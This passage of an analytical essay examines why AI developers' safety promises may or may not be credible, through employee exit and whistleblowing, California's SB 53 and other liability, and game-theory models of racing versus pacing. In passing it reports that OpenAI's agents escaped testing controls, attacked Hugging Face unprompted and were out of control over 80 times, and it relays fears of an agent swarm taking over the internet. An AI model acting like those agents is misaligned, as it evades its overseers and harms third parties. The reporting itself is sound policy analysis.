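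The signatories' financial interests also matched their principles. Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that the firing had put a nearly completed sale of employees' shares in doubt. Nobody can tell how much money mattered compared with loyalty to Altman or anger at the board. Staff who demanded that their company honor a pledge to pause would instead be acting against their financial interests, because a long pause would probably make their shares worth less.

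### Exit terms and the right to warn

In 2024 the main dispute was about whether people who left OpenAI could say why. Jan Leike resigned in May from the team working on how to control much more capable AI. He said publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power and that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety. The same week, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI's exit agreements barred former staff from ever criticizing the company or revealing that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned.

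Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, had refused to sign. He expected to lose shares that made up about 85% of his family's wealth as a result, which is a good reason to take his later warnings seriously. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares. But a penalty can keep people quiet even if the company never imposes it, as long as they believe it might. Outsiders therefore could not treat former employees' silence as a sign that all was well.

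Altman said he was embarrassed by the terms, and OpenAI released former employees from the non-disparagement clauses. In July, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its past agreements contained such clauses and said it would not enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns.

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees, eleven of them from OpenAI, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six signed anonymously. They argued that confidentiality agreements silenced some of the few people who could hold AI companies to account. They asked companies to:

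- stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks;
- set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts;
- let staff criticize the company openly, provided they protect trade secrets;
- refrain from punishing people who go public after other channels have failed.

OpenAI also changed its rules on selling shares. The old rules made it harder for former employees to take part in sales and penalized those who had joined competitors, according to Fortune (2024). In June, the company told staff that current and former employees could take part equally. This lowered the financial cost of leaving for a more careful rival.

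Former employees and the press won better exit terms and more freedom to speak. OpenAI gave up far less by making these concessions than it would have by delaying a model. The threat to vested shares also affected all current and prospective employees, whatever they believed about AI risk, while a broken safety promise would anger a smaller group.

Ordinary confidentiality rules still apply to current staff. *OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling confidential information. A company targeted by spies has good reason to enforce such rules, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether a dismissal protected trade secrets or punished dissent. Neither can a colleague who is wondering whether to report a problem. Apart from any legal protection for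 whistleblowers, that colleague has to rely on the company's restraint.

### Warnings that executives did not act on

Employees who learn of a problem usually start by telling their managers. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times story, describes emails in which two OpenAI employees told top executives they worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. According to the two employees, the company added no safeguards. The escape and the attack on Hugging Face came months later.

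Complaints about ordinary security went back further. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (AsiaOne, 2026) cites five people who said staff had raised concerns with top leaders and the board, in some cases before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Some concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. Will DePue, a researcher who left in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions showed the program was working.

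One of those actions came in August, when an executive reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to improve its security infrastructure, according to one of AsiaOne's sources. The timing suggests that the company acted more because of a public disaster in July than because of years of internal complaints, although the complaints may have helped it decide what to fix.

These reports probably make internal objections look weaker than they are, because people have little reason to call a reporter when executives listen to a warning and fix the problem. The sources also did not identify a specific published promise that OpenAI had broken. But the two emails are close to a direct test of whether an objection alone can slow a release, and in that case it could not. The employees had apparently not threatened to leave, and the public learned of their warning only after the harm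 was done.

Better security may also make it harder for employees to notice a broken promise. Anyone with access to OpenAI's main code repository could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. This worried security-minded staff because a spy could see them too, and OpenAI says it has since restricted access to sensitive work. The threat was real, since federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer in October 2026 on a charge of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. But when a company divides its secrets among small teams, fewer people can tell that it has skipped a test or ignored a threshold. In the earlier example, if the share of researchers who learn of a breach falls from 50% to 10%, only 1% of the researchers leave.

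### A petition and a resignation

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that automated AI research could outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They said that competitive pressure discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately setting the pace.

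The statement has nearly twice as many signatures as the 2023 OpenAI letter, but its signatories didn't threaten to resign or demand anything from their own employers. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed it. An employee risks little by signing something her boss has signed, so her signature is little evidence of whether she would give up her job over a broken promise.

The statement may still help employees act together later. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed partly because it helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be needed. He also wanted companies to start designing mechanisms for coordination before the government got involved. Someone considering a joint protest now knows that many colleagues share the worry, though not how many would leave.

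A resignation two months later got far more attention. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced he was leaving the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". According to *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press story in Fortune, his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development.

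Coxon gave up money to issue his warning. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested. He still owned shares in OpenAI, which he also criticized, and the warning could only reduce their value. His warning is therefore hard to dismiss as marketing.

Two current Anthropic employees then supported him publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and neither remark could have helped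 it do so.

Within about a week, industry leaders were calling for slower development, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access similar to its employees', and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI also said it would not go public that year while it continued its safety work. The resignation probably contributed, but the July hacks had already put the companies under pressure and might have led to similar steps without it.

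By the arithmetic above, Coxon's departure cost Anthropic about $10 million, too little to deter any company. His influence came from the audience he reached. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) included a photograph whose caption mentioned that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to halt development, so readers who had missed that news in February could learn it there. A resignation can therefore raise the chance that customers and lawmakers notice a broken promise, even if the company can easily replace the employee.

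But Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, though he feared what the pressure to race would do later. His case is good evidence that a departing researcher can be heard, but because he was not reporting a broken promise, it is only indirect evidence about what happens when a researcher reports one.

### Why worried employees stay

Anthropic's reversal in February 2026 was a better test of whether staff will defend a promise. Employees knew about it, some more than a year in advance, and many had told outsiders that the policy was binding. Yet Nolan wrote in September that Anthropic had largely avoided the kind of public resignation that had embarrassed OpenAI.

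Some employees, such as Drake Thomas, agreed with the change. Employees enforce what they value, which may differ from what the company promised. If they come to think a promise was a mistake, they won't resign to defend it.

Others may object but still think that leaving would make things worse. Coxon said that researchers see the hazards clearly and carry on because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He said people at Anthropic believe that no rival will act as responsibly. Someone who believes this judges her employer against its rivals rather than against its promises. Suppose she rates her company's care at 8 out of 10 and the next best company's at 5. A broken promise that lowers her company to 6 gives her no reason to move. Even a fall to 4 may not give her a reason if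 the other companies weaken their promises at the same time.

Such a belief can be sincere and correct, but it also gives an employee a reason to keep a very well-paid job. If she wants to guard against fooling herself, she could write down in advance what her company would have to do to make her leave. She could also show the list to a colleague, who would notice if she revised it.

The pay is large enough to matter. OpenAI and Anthropic employees have sold about $14 billion of shares, more than $9 billion of it at OpenAI, according to HR Reporter's *AI liquidity*, citing The Information. In an October 2025 sale at OpenAI, more than 600 current and former employees sold $6.6 billion of shares, an average of about $11 million each. More than 75 of them sold the $30 million maximum, according to HODL FM, citing The Wall Street Journal.

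An employee who is still earning shares has a reason to stay, and one who has earned shares but not sold them has a reason to want the company to grow. When Anthropic held a share sale in April 2026 at a valuation of $350 billion, fewer employees sold than expected because they preferred to keep their shares, according to the newsletter Augment Pulse. The funding round in late May more than doubled the value of those shares. An employee who kept hers would lose a good deal of money if Anthropic stopped training new models for a year.

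Cash has the opposite effect, however. Someone with $11 million in the bank can resign on principle much more easily than someone with a mortgage and a promise of future shares. Share sales and public listings may therefore free some employees to object, though many of them will still have their next grant of shares to lose.

When the employees most worried about safety leave, those who remain have less power to hold the company to its promises. Hirschman saw that if the members who care most about quality leave first, an organization loses the people most likely to complain. Suppose 300 of the developer's 1,000 researchers care strongly about safety, and a broken promise drives out a third of them. At $10 million each, the 100 departures cost the developer $1 billion. If it replaces them with people who care less, a second breach that drives out a third of the remaining 200 costs only about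 $670 million. Something like this may have happened at OpenAI in 2024, when, by Kokotajlo's estimate, the number of people working on the safety of highly capable AI fell from about 30 to 16.

Employees who leave can strengthen the careful faction at another company, as Leike did by joining Anthropic. But the most careful company then employs many people who couldn't find a more careful employer. Its leaders can weaken a promise with less fear of losing them, as long as the company remains more careful than its rivals.

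Automation will probably reduce employees' power further. *Pacing the Frontier* says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. At first, this may make some people harder to replace, because a company loses more work when a researcher who directs a hundred AI agents quits. Later, the company may be able to do without her. Anthropic's remaining promise to delay is partly meant for that situation. Its researchers could still tell the public if the company broke the promise, but threatening to resign would put much less pressure on it.

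## How legal liability changes the price of breaking a promise

A court can penalize a developer for breaking a promise even if customers never hear about it and employees don't mind. A law that allows this turns cheap talk into a tied-hands signal, because the developer faces a penalty only if it breaks the promise.

Let p be the chance that the state discovers a breach and wins in court, F the penalty, and g what the developer gains from the breach. If the developer cares only about money, the law deters the breach when p × F is greater than g.

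California's Senate Bill 53 limits the fine, F, to $1 million per violation. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $81 billion a year in October 2026. Suppose that skipping a promised safeguard let a company of that size release a model early and raised one month's revenue by 1%, or about $67.5 million. If the state punished one such breach in ten with the maximum fine, the expected penalty would be $100,000, and the gain would be about 675 times as large. Even if the company were certain to pay the full fine, the gain would be more than 67 times the penalty.

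Before passing the bill, lawmakers lowered both the chance of catching a breach (p) and the fine for it (F). According to the California State Assembly analysis, amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows that an earlier version also required yearly outside compliance audits from 2030, which would have made breaches easier to discover. But even a $10 million fine imposed with certainty would not have outweighed a $68 million gain. Fines of this size can deter a developer from skipping a report that would have taken some staff time, but not from releasing a valuable model.

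### What SB 53 does to a published framework

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires the largest developers to do the following:

- Write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
- Publish a summary of the risk assessments they carried out under the framework, with the results, when they release a new model.
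- Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, how they manage it, or whether they are following their framework.
- Publish any material change to the framework within 30 days, with a justification.

Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which depends on how severe the violation is. The law doesn't define how to count violations, so a company that released three models without a promised test might face one penalty or three.

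Whistleblowers could raise p. If an employee whose job includes managing the risk of serious incidents reports a danger or a violation to the Attorney General, federal authorities or managers who can investigate, the developer may not punish her for it. If she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. The largest developers must also let these employees report anonymously within the company. These protections do not cover reports to journalists, and a researcher who trains models but has no role in managing these risks has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

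### A developer can change the text instead

SB 53 requires a developer to follow its framework but does not require the framework to stay as strict. A developer can therefore lawfully weaken or drop a promise, provided it publishes the revised framework and gives a reason.

Fines can achieve less when a developer can rewrite its promises. Suppose a developer would lose 10 by keeping a promise, 7 in expected penalties by breaking it, and 3 in embarrassment by rewriting it. The developer rewrites it. Raising the expected penalty to 20 changes nothing, because rewriting is still the smallest loss. The fine matters mainly when the developer fails to rewrite the promise in time, for instance because it discovers only after a release that somebody skipped a test.

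The ban on misleading statements slightly limits how a company can rewrite its promises, because the published justification has to be honest. A company that dropped a safeguard to keep up with a rival would risk breaking the ban by attributing the change to new scientific evidence. But a sincere promise does not become a false statement when the company later changes its mind. Anthropic's general pledge to pause stayed in force for almost eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, while staff were preparing to drop it. Nothing suggests that Anthropic broke the pledge in those weeks, so the pledge would be hard to call misleading under this law.

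### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

The first public test of the duty to comply came five weeks after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) is dated February 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project alleged OpenAI had violated both SB 53 and its own framework by releasing the model without the disputed misalignment safeguards.

OpenAI replied that its framework was ambiguously worded and did not require those safeguards for this model. According to Gallagher, OpenAI wrote in the introduction to the model's safety report that it was "activating associated safeguards", but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

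That acknowledgment would help OpenAI against a charge of misleading the public, especially since the law exempts statements a company made reasonably and in good faith. It would help less against a charge of failing to comply, which has no such exemption. OpenAI's best defense against that second charge is that the framework never clearly required the safeguards. I find the critics' reading more natural, but a court might not fine a company over a sentence that reasonable people can read two ways.

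No official action on this allegation appears to have become public by early December 2026. The Attorney General may have found the complaint weak or may be investigating it privately. But ten months without visible action suggest that p, the probability of enforcement, is low for a breach that hurts nobody.

The group made three more allegations in September. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May to satisfy the law, sets out risk tiers for cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control. Forlini reports that OpenAI assigned none of these tiers to GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It had assessed the later models under its Preparedness Framework.

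OpenAI has some discretion under its governance framework because it promises to use tiers only "where appropriate and practicable". The allegation is strongest on loss of control. OpenAI says in the governance framework that it currently estimates that risk, and the law requires a summary of the results of such assessments. According to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control.

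### The state sues under older laws

California acted faster after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. It opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). It sued on November 16.

In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. The office calls these assurances misleading and says that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, reports that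 an OpenAI spokesperson said the suit seemed to single the company out over a problem every major lab has identified. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53. One likely reason is that a court can order a company to change its conduct under the older laws, whereas SB 53's penalty clause allows only fines. Private groups can also sue under the unfair competition law, as four nonprofits did four days earlier when they sought a court order against five developers in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

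| Law | What it punishes | Who can sue | What the developer could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Breaking its own framework, or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | The Attorney General | Up to $1 million per violation |
| California's unfair competition law | Unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices | Public prosecutors, and private parties who lost money or property | Up to $2,500 per violation in public suits, and freedom to continue the practice |
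| Federal securities law | Material falsehoods told to investors | Investors and the federal securities regulator | Up to the investors' losses, plus any government penalties |

The $2,500 penalty can add up because courts can count a great many violations. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each violation. A company that made a misleading safety claim to millions of users could face a much larger penalty under this law than under SB 53.

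Consumer-protection law, including the federal rules Kelley Drye pointed to, works best against false claims about the present. If a company says "We test our models in a secure environment," a court can compare that claim with company records. It is harder to punish a company that breaks a promise such as "We will pause if a model becomes too dangerous," because the company can say it meant the promise when it made it. Liability therefore makes statements about current practice much more credible, but adds much less credibility to a pledge to pause.

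### Why selling shares raises the price

A company that sells shares to the public must publish a prospectus. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue over a material falsehood in the prospectus or other registration documents without proving that the company meant to deceive them. The possible damages grow with the size of the offering. Suppose a developer sells $50 billion of shares, which fall 10% when investors learn that a statement in its prospectus about safety testing was false. The developer could owe up to $5 billion. Even a one in twenty chance of paying that much is an expected cost of $250 million, more than the gain from the early release in the first example.

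A safety statement in a prospectus is more credible than the same statement in a blog post. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's October 2026 filing keeps the company's promise to admit embedded outside evaluators but does not promise to slow down alone. Readers can therefore trust the promise about evaluators more than before.

Risk warnings in a prospectus need to be read differently because they can reduce a company's liability. Anthropic's risk section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Nolan quotes its warning that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Investors who have read that warning can hardly claim that Anthropic hid the danger, so the warning is less of an admission than it appears.

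Securities law also protects investors rather than the other people a broken safety promise could harm. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing has little about the risks to everybody else. Investors can recover damages only if they lose money. If a developer broke a pledge to pause and its new model sold well, the shares would probably rise, and shareholders would have no loss to sue over.

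### Does liability make companies write vaguely?

A clear promise is easier to enforce than a vague one, so liability gives developers a reason to be vague. Courts often treat a line like "we take safety seriously" as too general to mislead anyone.

Suppose a clear promise brings a developer trust worth 3 and a vague one brings 2. A careful developer has a 10% chance of paying a penalty for breaking the clear promise, through an accident or a dispute over wording, and a careless one has an 80% chance. The clear promise brings 1 more in trust, so it is worth the extra risk only if the expected penalty is below 1. This requires a penalty below 10 for the careful developer and below 1.25 for the careless one. If the penalty is between 1.25 and 10, only careful developers make the clear promise, so making it is evidence of care. With a smaller penalty, careless developers make it too, and with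 a larger one, even careful developers choose the vague promise.

Mistakes by regulators narrow the useful range of penalties. If the careful developer's chance of paying rose to 40%, it would switch to vague wording at any penalty above 2.5. SB 53's good-faith exemption reduces this danger for statements, but it doesn't protect a careful developer that accidentally breaks a detailed clause in its framework.

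On this model, a $1 million fine should hardly affect how anyone words a promise, because it is so small next to the value of public trust. A company's lawyers may worry more about a damaging ruling, or about investors using that ruling in their own lawsuits.

Anthropic and OpenAI have each put their legal commitments in a separate document, which is the best evidence that companies limit what they promise under the law. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it wrote that developers should answer for the commitments in their frameworks or face monetary penalties. Shortly before the law took effect, it put its own legal commitments in the Frontier Compliance Framework and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as what it calls its "voluntary safety policy". Gallagher describes the compliance document as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them.

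In May 2026, three months after the GPT-5.3-Codex allegation, OpenAI similarly wrote that its new governance framework was designed to meet "baseline legal requirements", and it kept the Preparedness Framework for practices that go further. If the same dispute arose again, OpenAI could argue that the disputed clause was no longer part of its legal framework. That argument might fail, because SB 53 broadly defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and the Preparedness Framework seems to fit that definition. No court has decided whether a company can choose which of its documents the law covers.

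Parts of OpenAI's governance framework are vague. It leaves threshold decisions to "holistic judgment" and calls most of its loss-of-control tiers "exploratory". Other parts are fairly definite. A model reaches the top cyber tier if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI also says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level, although OpenAI itself decides what is acceptable. The framework's coverage of loss of control makes it broader than the voluntary one.

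Liability also poorly explains the largest retreat, Anthropic's decision to drop its pause pledge. Anthropic had already moved its legal commitments elsewhere by then, and it gave competition as a main reason. Developers don't always resist stricter law, either. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI asked California in August 2026 to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed. But the request came just after a public disaster, and a stronger law would bind OpenAI's rivals too.

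The companies may have written separate documents for reasons other than limiting their liability, since OpenAI's also serves as its public summary for the European Union's Code of Practice. I think liability probably influenced where these companies put their detailed promises, but there is only weak evidence that it made them promise less overall.

Requiring companies to give detail would reduce their incentive to be vague. In the LessWrong discussion of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, one participant argued that penalizing false statements does more good than harm if companies also have to say enough about catastrophic risk. SB 53 lists the topics a framework must cover but sets few standards for what it must promise. Gallagher adds that audits would achieve little while the text is easy to satisfy, and wants an independent body to write the standards, as one does for financial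 accounting. She also reports Dean Ball's opposing view that the law's flexibility may be a strength, because the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define best practices.

Anyone judging a particular promise needs to know which document contains it. A strict clause in the framework a developer has named as its legal one is a tied-hands signal, though a weak one because the penalty is only $1 million per violation. If the same clause appears only in the voluntary policy, the developer has chosen not to risk even that penalty.

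## Which game the developers are playing: prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

A developer may keep a promise to slow down even if customers, employees and courts would not penalize it for breaking the promise, because it may prefer a joint slowdown to winning a race. Whether it keeps the promise depends on what it expects its rivals to do and what it would gain by overtaking them.

Suppose developers A and B each choose either to race or to pace, which means taking the time to make each new model safe before moving on. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

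The stag hunt takes its name from a story by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can run off after a hare.

| Stag hunt | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If both developers pace, neither wants to switch, because racing would give it 3 instead of 4. If both race, neither wants to switch, because pacing alone would give it 0 instead of 2. Suppose A thinks B will pace with probability p. A's expected payoff is then 4p from pacing and 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p from racing. Pacing is at least as good if 4p ≥ 2 + p, which means p ≥ 2/3.

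Changing the 3 to a 5 produces a prisoner's dilemma.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Racing is now worth 5p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 3p to A, which exceeds 4p by 2 − p. Since p is at most 1, racing is always better for A by at least 1.

A promise can help in the stag hunt because only doubt that B will pace keeps A from pacing. If B's promise raises p from 0.5 to 0.8, pacing goes from worse than racing (2 versus 2.5) to better (3.2 versus 2.8). In the prisoner's dilemma, the same promise narrows racing's advantage but cannot eliminate it. Racing is worth 3.5 versus 2 for pacing at p = 0.5, and 4.4 versus 3.2 at p = 0.8.

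### Aumann's objection

Aumann argued in "Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing" (1990) that a promise shouldn't help even in a stag hunt like this one. If A has decided to race, it gets 3 if B paces and 2 if B races. A therefore wants B to pace whatever A plans to do, and would say "I will pace" in either case, so B learns nothing from the promise. The promise is self-committing, because A would want to keep it if B believed it, but it is not self-signaling.

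The objection would fail if a racing developer preferred its rivals to race too. That is hard to imagine in AI, where a racing company nearly always prefers slower competitors.

Farrell and Rabin thought the argument had force but suspected that talk would still help the hunters coordinate a lot. One reason is that A may not yet have decided whether to pace or race when it speaks. If A expects B to believe its promise, A does better by pacing (4) than by racing (3), so it has no motive to deceive. A developer gains from lying only if it is going to race anyway, perhaps because it doubts that the other will believe it.

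### What happens when people can talk first

In "Communication in Coordination Games" (1992), the economist Russell Cooper and three colleagues had pairs of people choose between a safe option and a risky one. The safe option earned 800 points whatever the other person did. The risky one earned 1,000 if both chose it and 0 otherwise, so it made sense only for someone at least 80% sure that the other person would choose it too. Without messages, the two players almost never both chose the risky option. When one player could announce an intention beforehand, 53% of pairs did, and when both could, 91% did.

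These results do not answer Aumann's objection, because a player who chose the safe option got 800 whatever the other player did and so had no reason to mislead them. Gary Charness tested the objection in "Self-Serving Cheap Talk" (2000), using payoffs that did give such a player a reason to lie. Messages still led most pairs to the better outcome when the sender wrote the message before choosing an action, but they worked less well when the sender had already chosen. This finding suggests that listeners should give less weight to a call for restraint from a developer that has already begun its next large training run.

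Coordination is harder in larger groups. In a 1990 experiment by John Van Huyck and two colleagues, each person in a group of about 15 picked a number from 1 to 7. Everyone earned more when the group's lowest number was higher, but anyone who picked above the lowest number earned less than if they had matched it. By the tenth round, 72% of players were choosing 1, which led to the worst outcome for the group. Andreas Blume and Andreas Ortmann (2007) ran similar games with groups of nine, but had every player announce a number first. These messages helped groups move quickly toward the best outcome.

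Talk also helps in prisoner's dilemmas, where theory predicts it should have no effect. David Sally's 1995 review of more than 100 experiments found that face-to-face discussion raised cooperation in one-round dilemmas by more than 45 percentage points. The stakes in such experiments are usually small, but on the British game show *Golden Balls*, two contestants talked and then secretly chose to split or steal a jackpot that averaged over $20,000, and about 53% of contestants chose to split.

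A likely explanation is that many people dislike breaking their word to someone's face. If guilt takes 2 off the reward for cheating, the 5 becomes a 3 and the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. Guilt may have this effect between two chief executives who know each other, but it is less likely to sway a board of directors that answers to shareholders. A social media post is also a poor substitute for a conversation. In a 2010 review, the psychologist Daniel Balliet found that written messages helped much less than face-to-face discussion.

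### Which payoffs fit AI

Whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends on what a developer would do if it were sure that its rivals had slowed down. Many people call the race a prisoner's dilemma. Axios did so in July 2026, arguing that AI may be safer if everyone slows down together but any company that slows alone risks defeat. That description fits both games, since a developer that slows down alone gets 0 in each table.

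*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by the philosopher Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, calls the race to the bottom on safety "a collective action problem". Felstead (2026) quotes the phrase in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* The 2019 paper treats the payoffs as changeable. It names five things that make cooperation more likely, and each corresponds to a number in the stag hunt.

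| What helps | In the stag hunt table |
|---|---|
| More trust that others will cooperate | A higher p |
| A larger shared benefit from cooperating | The 4 rises |
| Less harm to a developer that cooperates alone | The 0 rises |
| Less advantage from exploiting a cooperator | The 3 falls |
| A worse result for everyone if all race | The 2 falls |

Moving any one of these four payoffs by 1 in the direction that favors pacing lowers the confidence A needs in B from 2/3 to 1/2. Companies and governments can therefore make pacing easier without making anyone more trustworthy, for instance by sharing safety research or helping a company keep its customers if it slows down.

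Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman give the best-known argument for the stag hunt in "The Manhattan Trap", which is about countries rather than companies. They start from the usual reason for racing, that superintelligent AI would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If so, rivals will know it too, and may attack or sabotage a country that is about to win. Racing also leaves less time to make sure the AI stays under control, and a victory would concentrate so much power that it could undermine the winner's own democracy. Katzke and Futerman conclude that winning the race is worth less than joint restraint, and they call this a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt.

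The argument is strongest against someone who believes both that AI will be overwhelmingly powerful and that racing to build it is fairly safe. It applies less well to companies, because the company that wins collects the profits while most of the harm from an accident would fall on others. It also depends on decision-makers accepting its assumptions about the risks.

A developer's estimate of the risk of losing control of its AI can determine which game it is in. Suppose a developer that races alone gets 6 if it keeps control and 0 if it loses control, with the other payoffs unchanged. If it puts the risk at one in six, racing alone is worth 5 to it, and it is in a prisoner's dilemma. If it puts the risk at one in two, racing alone is worth 3, and it is in a stag hunt. The game changes at a risk of one in three, where racing alone is worth 4, the same as mutual restraint. If the winner takes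 the whole market and the prize is 12, the game changes only at a risk of two in three.

Two developers in the same race can therefore agree on the prize and still be playing different games. If A has stag-hunt payoffs and B has prisoner's-dilemma payoffs, B will race, and A will race too once it realizes this. A developer frightened enough to prefer stopping even if its rivals raced would not need a promise from anyone. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but that it does not believe this.

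Having more rivals makes pacing harder. Suppose a pacer gets 0 if even one rival races, and a developer thinks each rival will pace with probability 0.9, independently of the others. With three rivals, the chance that all of them pace is 0.9³, or 73%, which is above the two-thirds that the stag hunt requires. With a fourth rival, the chance falls to 66%, just below that threshold.

China is the rival that American developers mention most. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that pacing in democracies "will be limited by the lead that U.S. companies have". If they slowed by more than that, projects linked to the Chinese government would pull ahead. On this view, with a six-month lead, American companies could slow down by up to six months and worry only about each other. A longer slowdown would also depend on Chinese developers, who had promised them nothing. Amodei thinks a limited slowdown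 might suit both countries. ABC News quotes him as saying that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" sacrifices little strategic advantage, which implies that a lone pacer's payoff is well above 0 if the slowdown is mild.

### What Anthropic's offer to pause reveals

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* called for a way to slow or pause frontier development worldwide. The company wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if there were reliable ways to check and other leading developers verifiably did the same.

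A developer in a prisoner's dilemma would not want to pause even if it knew that everyone else had, so Anthropic was in effect describing its own payoffs as those of a stag hunt. Yet the same essay called the incentive to cheat quietly "enormous", since whoever continued could take the lead, which sounds like a prisoner's dilemma. Both statements can be sincere if Anthropic thinks that it would resist the temptation and others would not. Felstead notes that each company might consider itself more careful than its competitors and so keep going. Companies that would all rather pace could end up racing because they misjudge each other.

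However, the offer is weak evidence about Anthropic's intentions. It committed the company to little, because nobody could yet do the checking it depended on, and a company planning to cheat would have made the same offer. According to Outlook Business, Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry, argued that Anthropic did not really want to pause and had raised the idea with its expected share listing in mind. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, mocked Anthropic for warning that the technology could end humanity and then racing ahead anyway.

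Sacks was right that Anthropic was racing, but this doesn't show that the offer was insincere. A developer with stag-hunt payoffs also races if it thinks its rivals are less than two-thirds likely to pace. *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' statement from July, described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", which a company would face in either game.

OpenAI disagreed in June, arguing that democratic governments must set the rules, "not private companies acting alone" (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026)). This advice makes sense in a prisoner's dilemma, where only changing the payoffs will help. It also suits a company that wants to carry on until a law is passed.

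### The calls to slow down in September 2026

On September 12, 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must improve their models more slowly, because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He feared that a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. He wrote that pacing means taking enough time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm it, and that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

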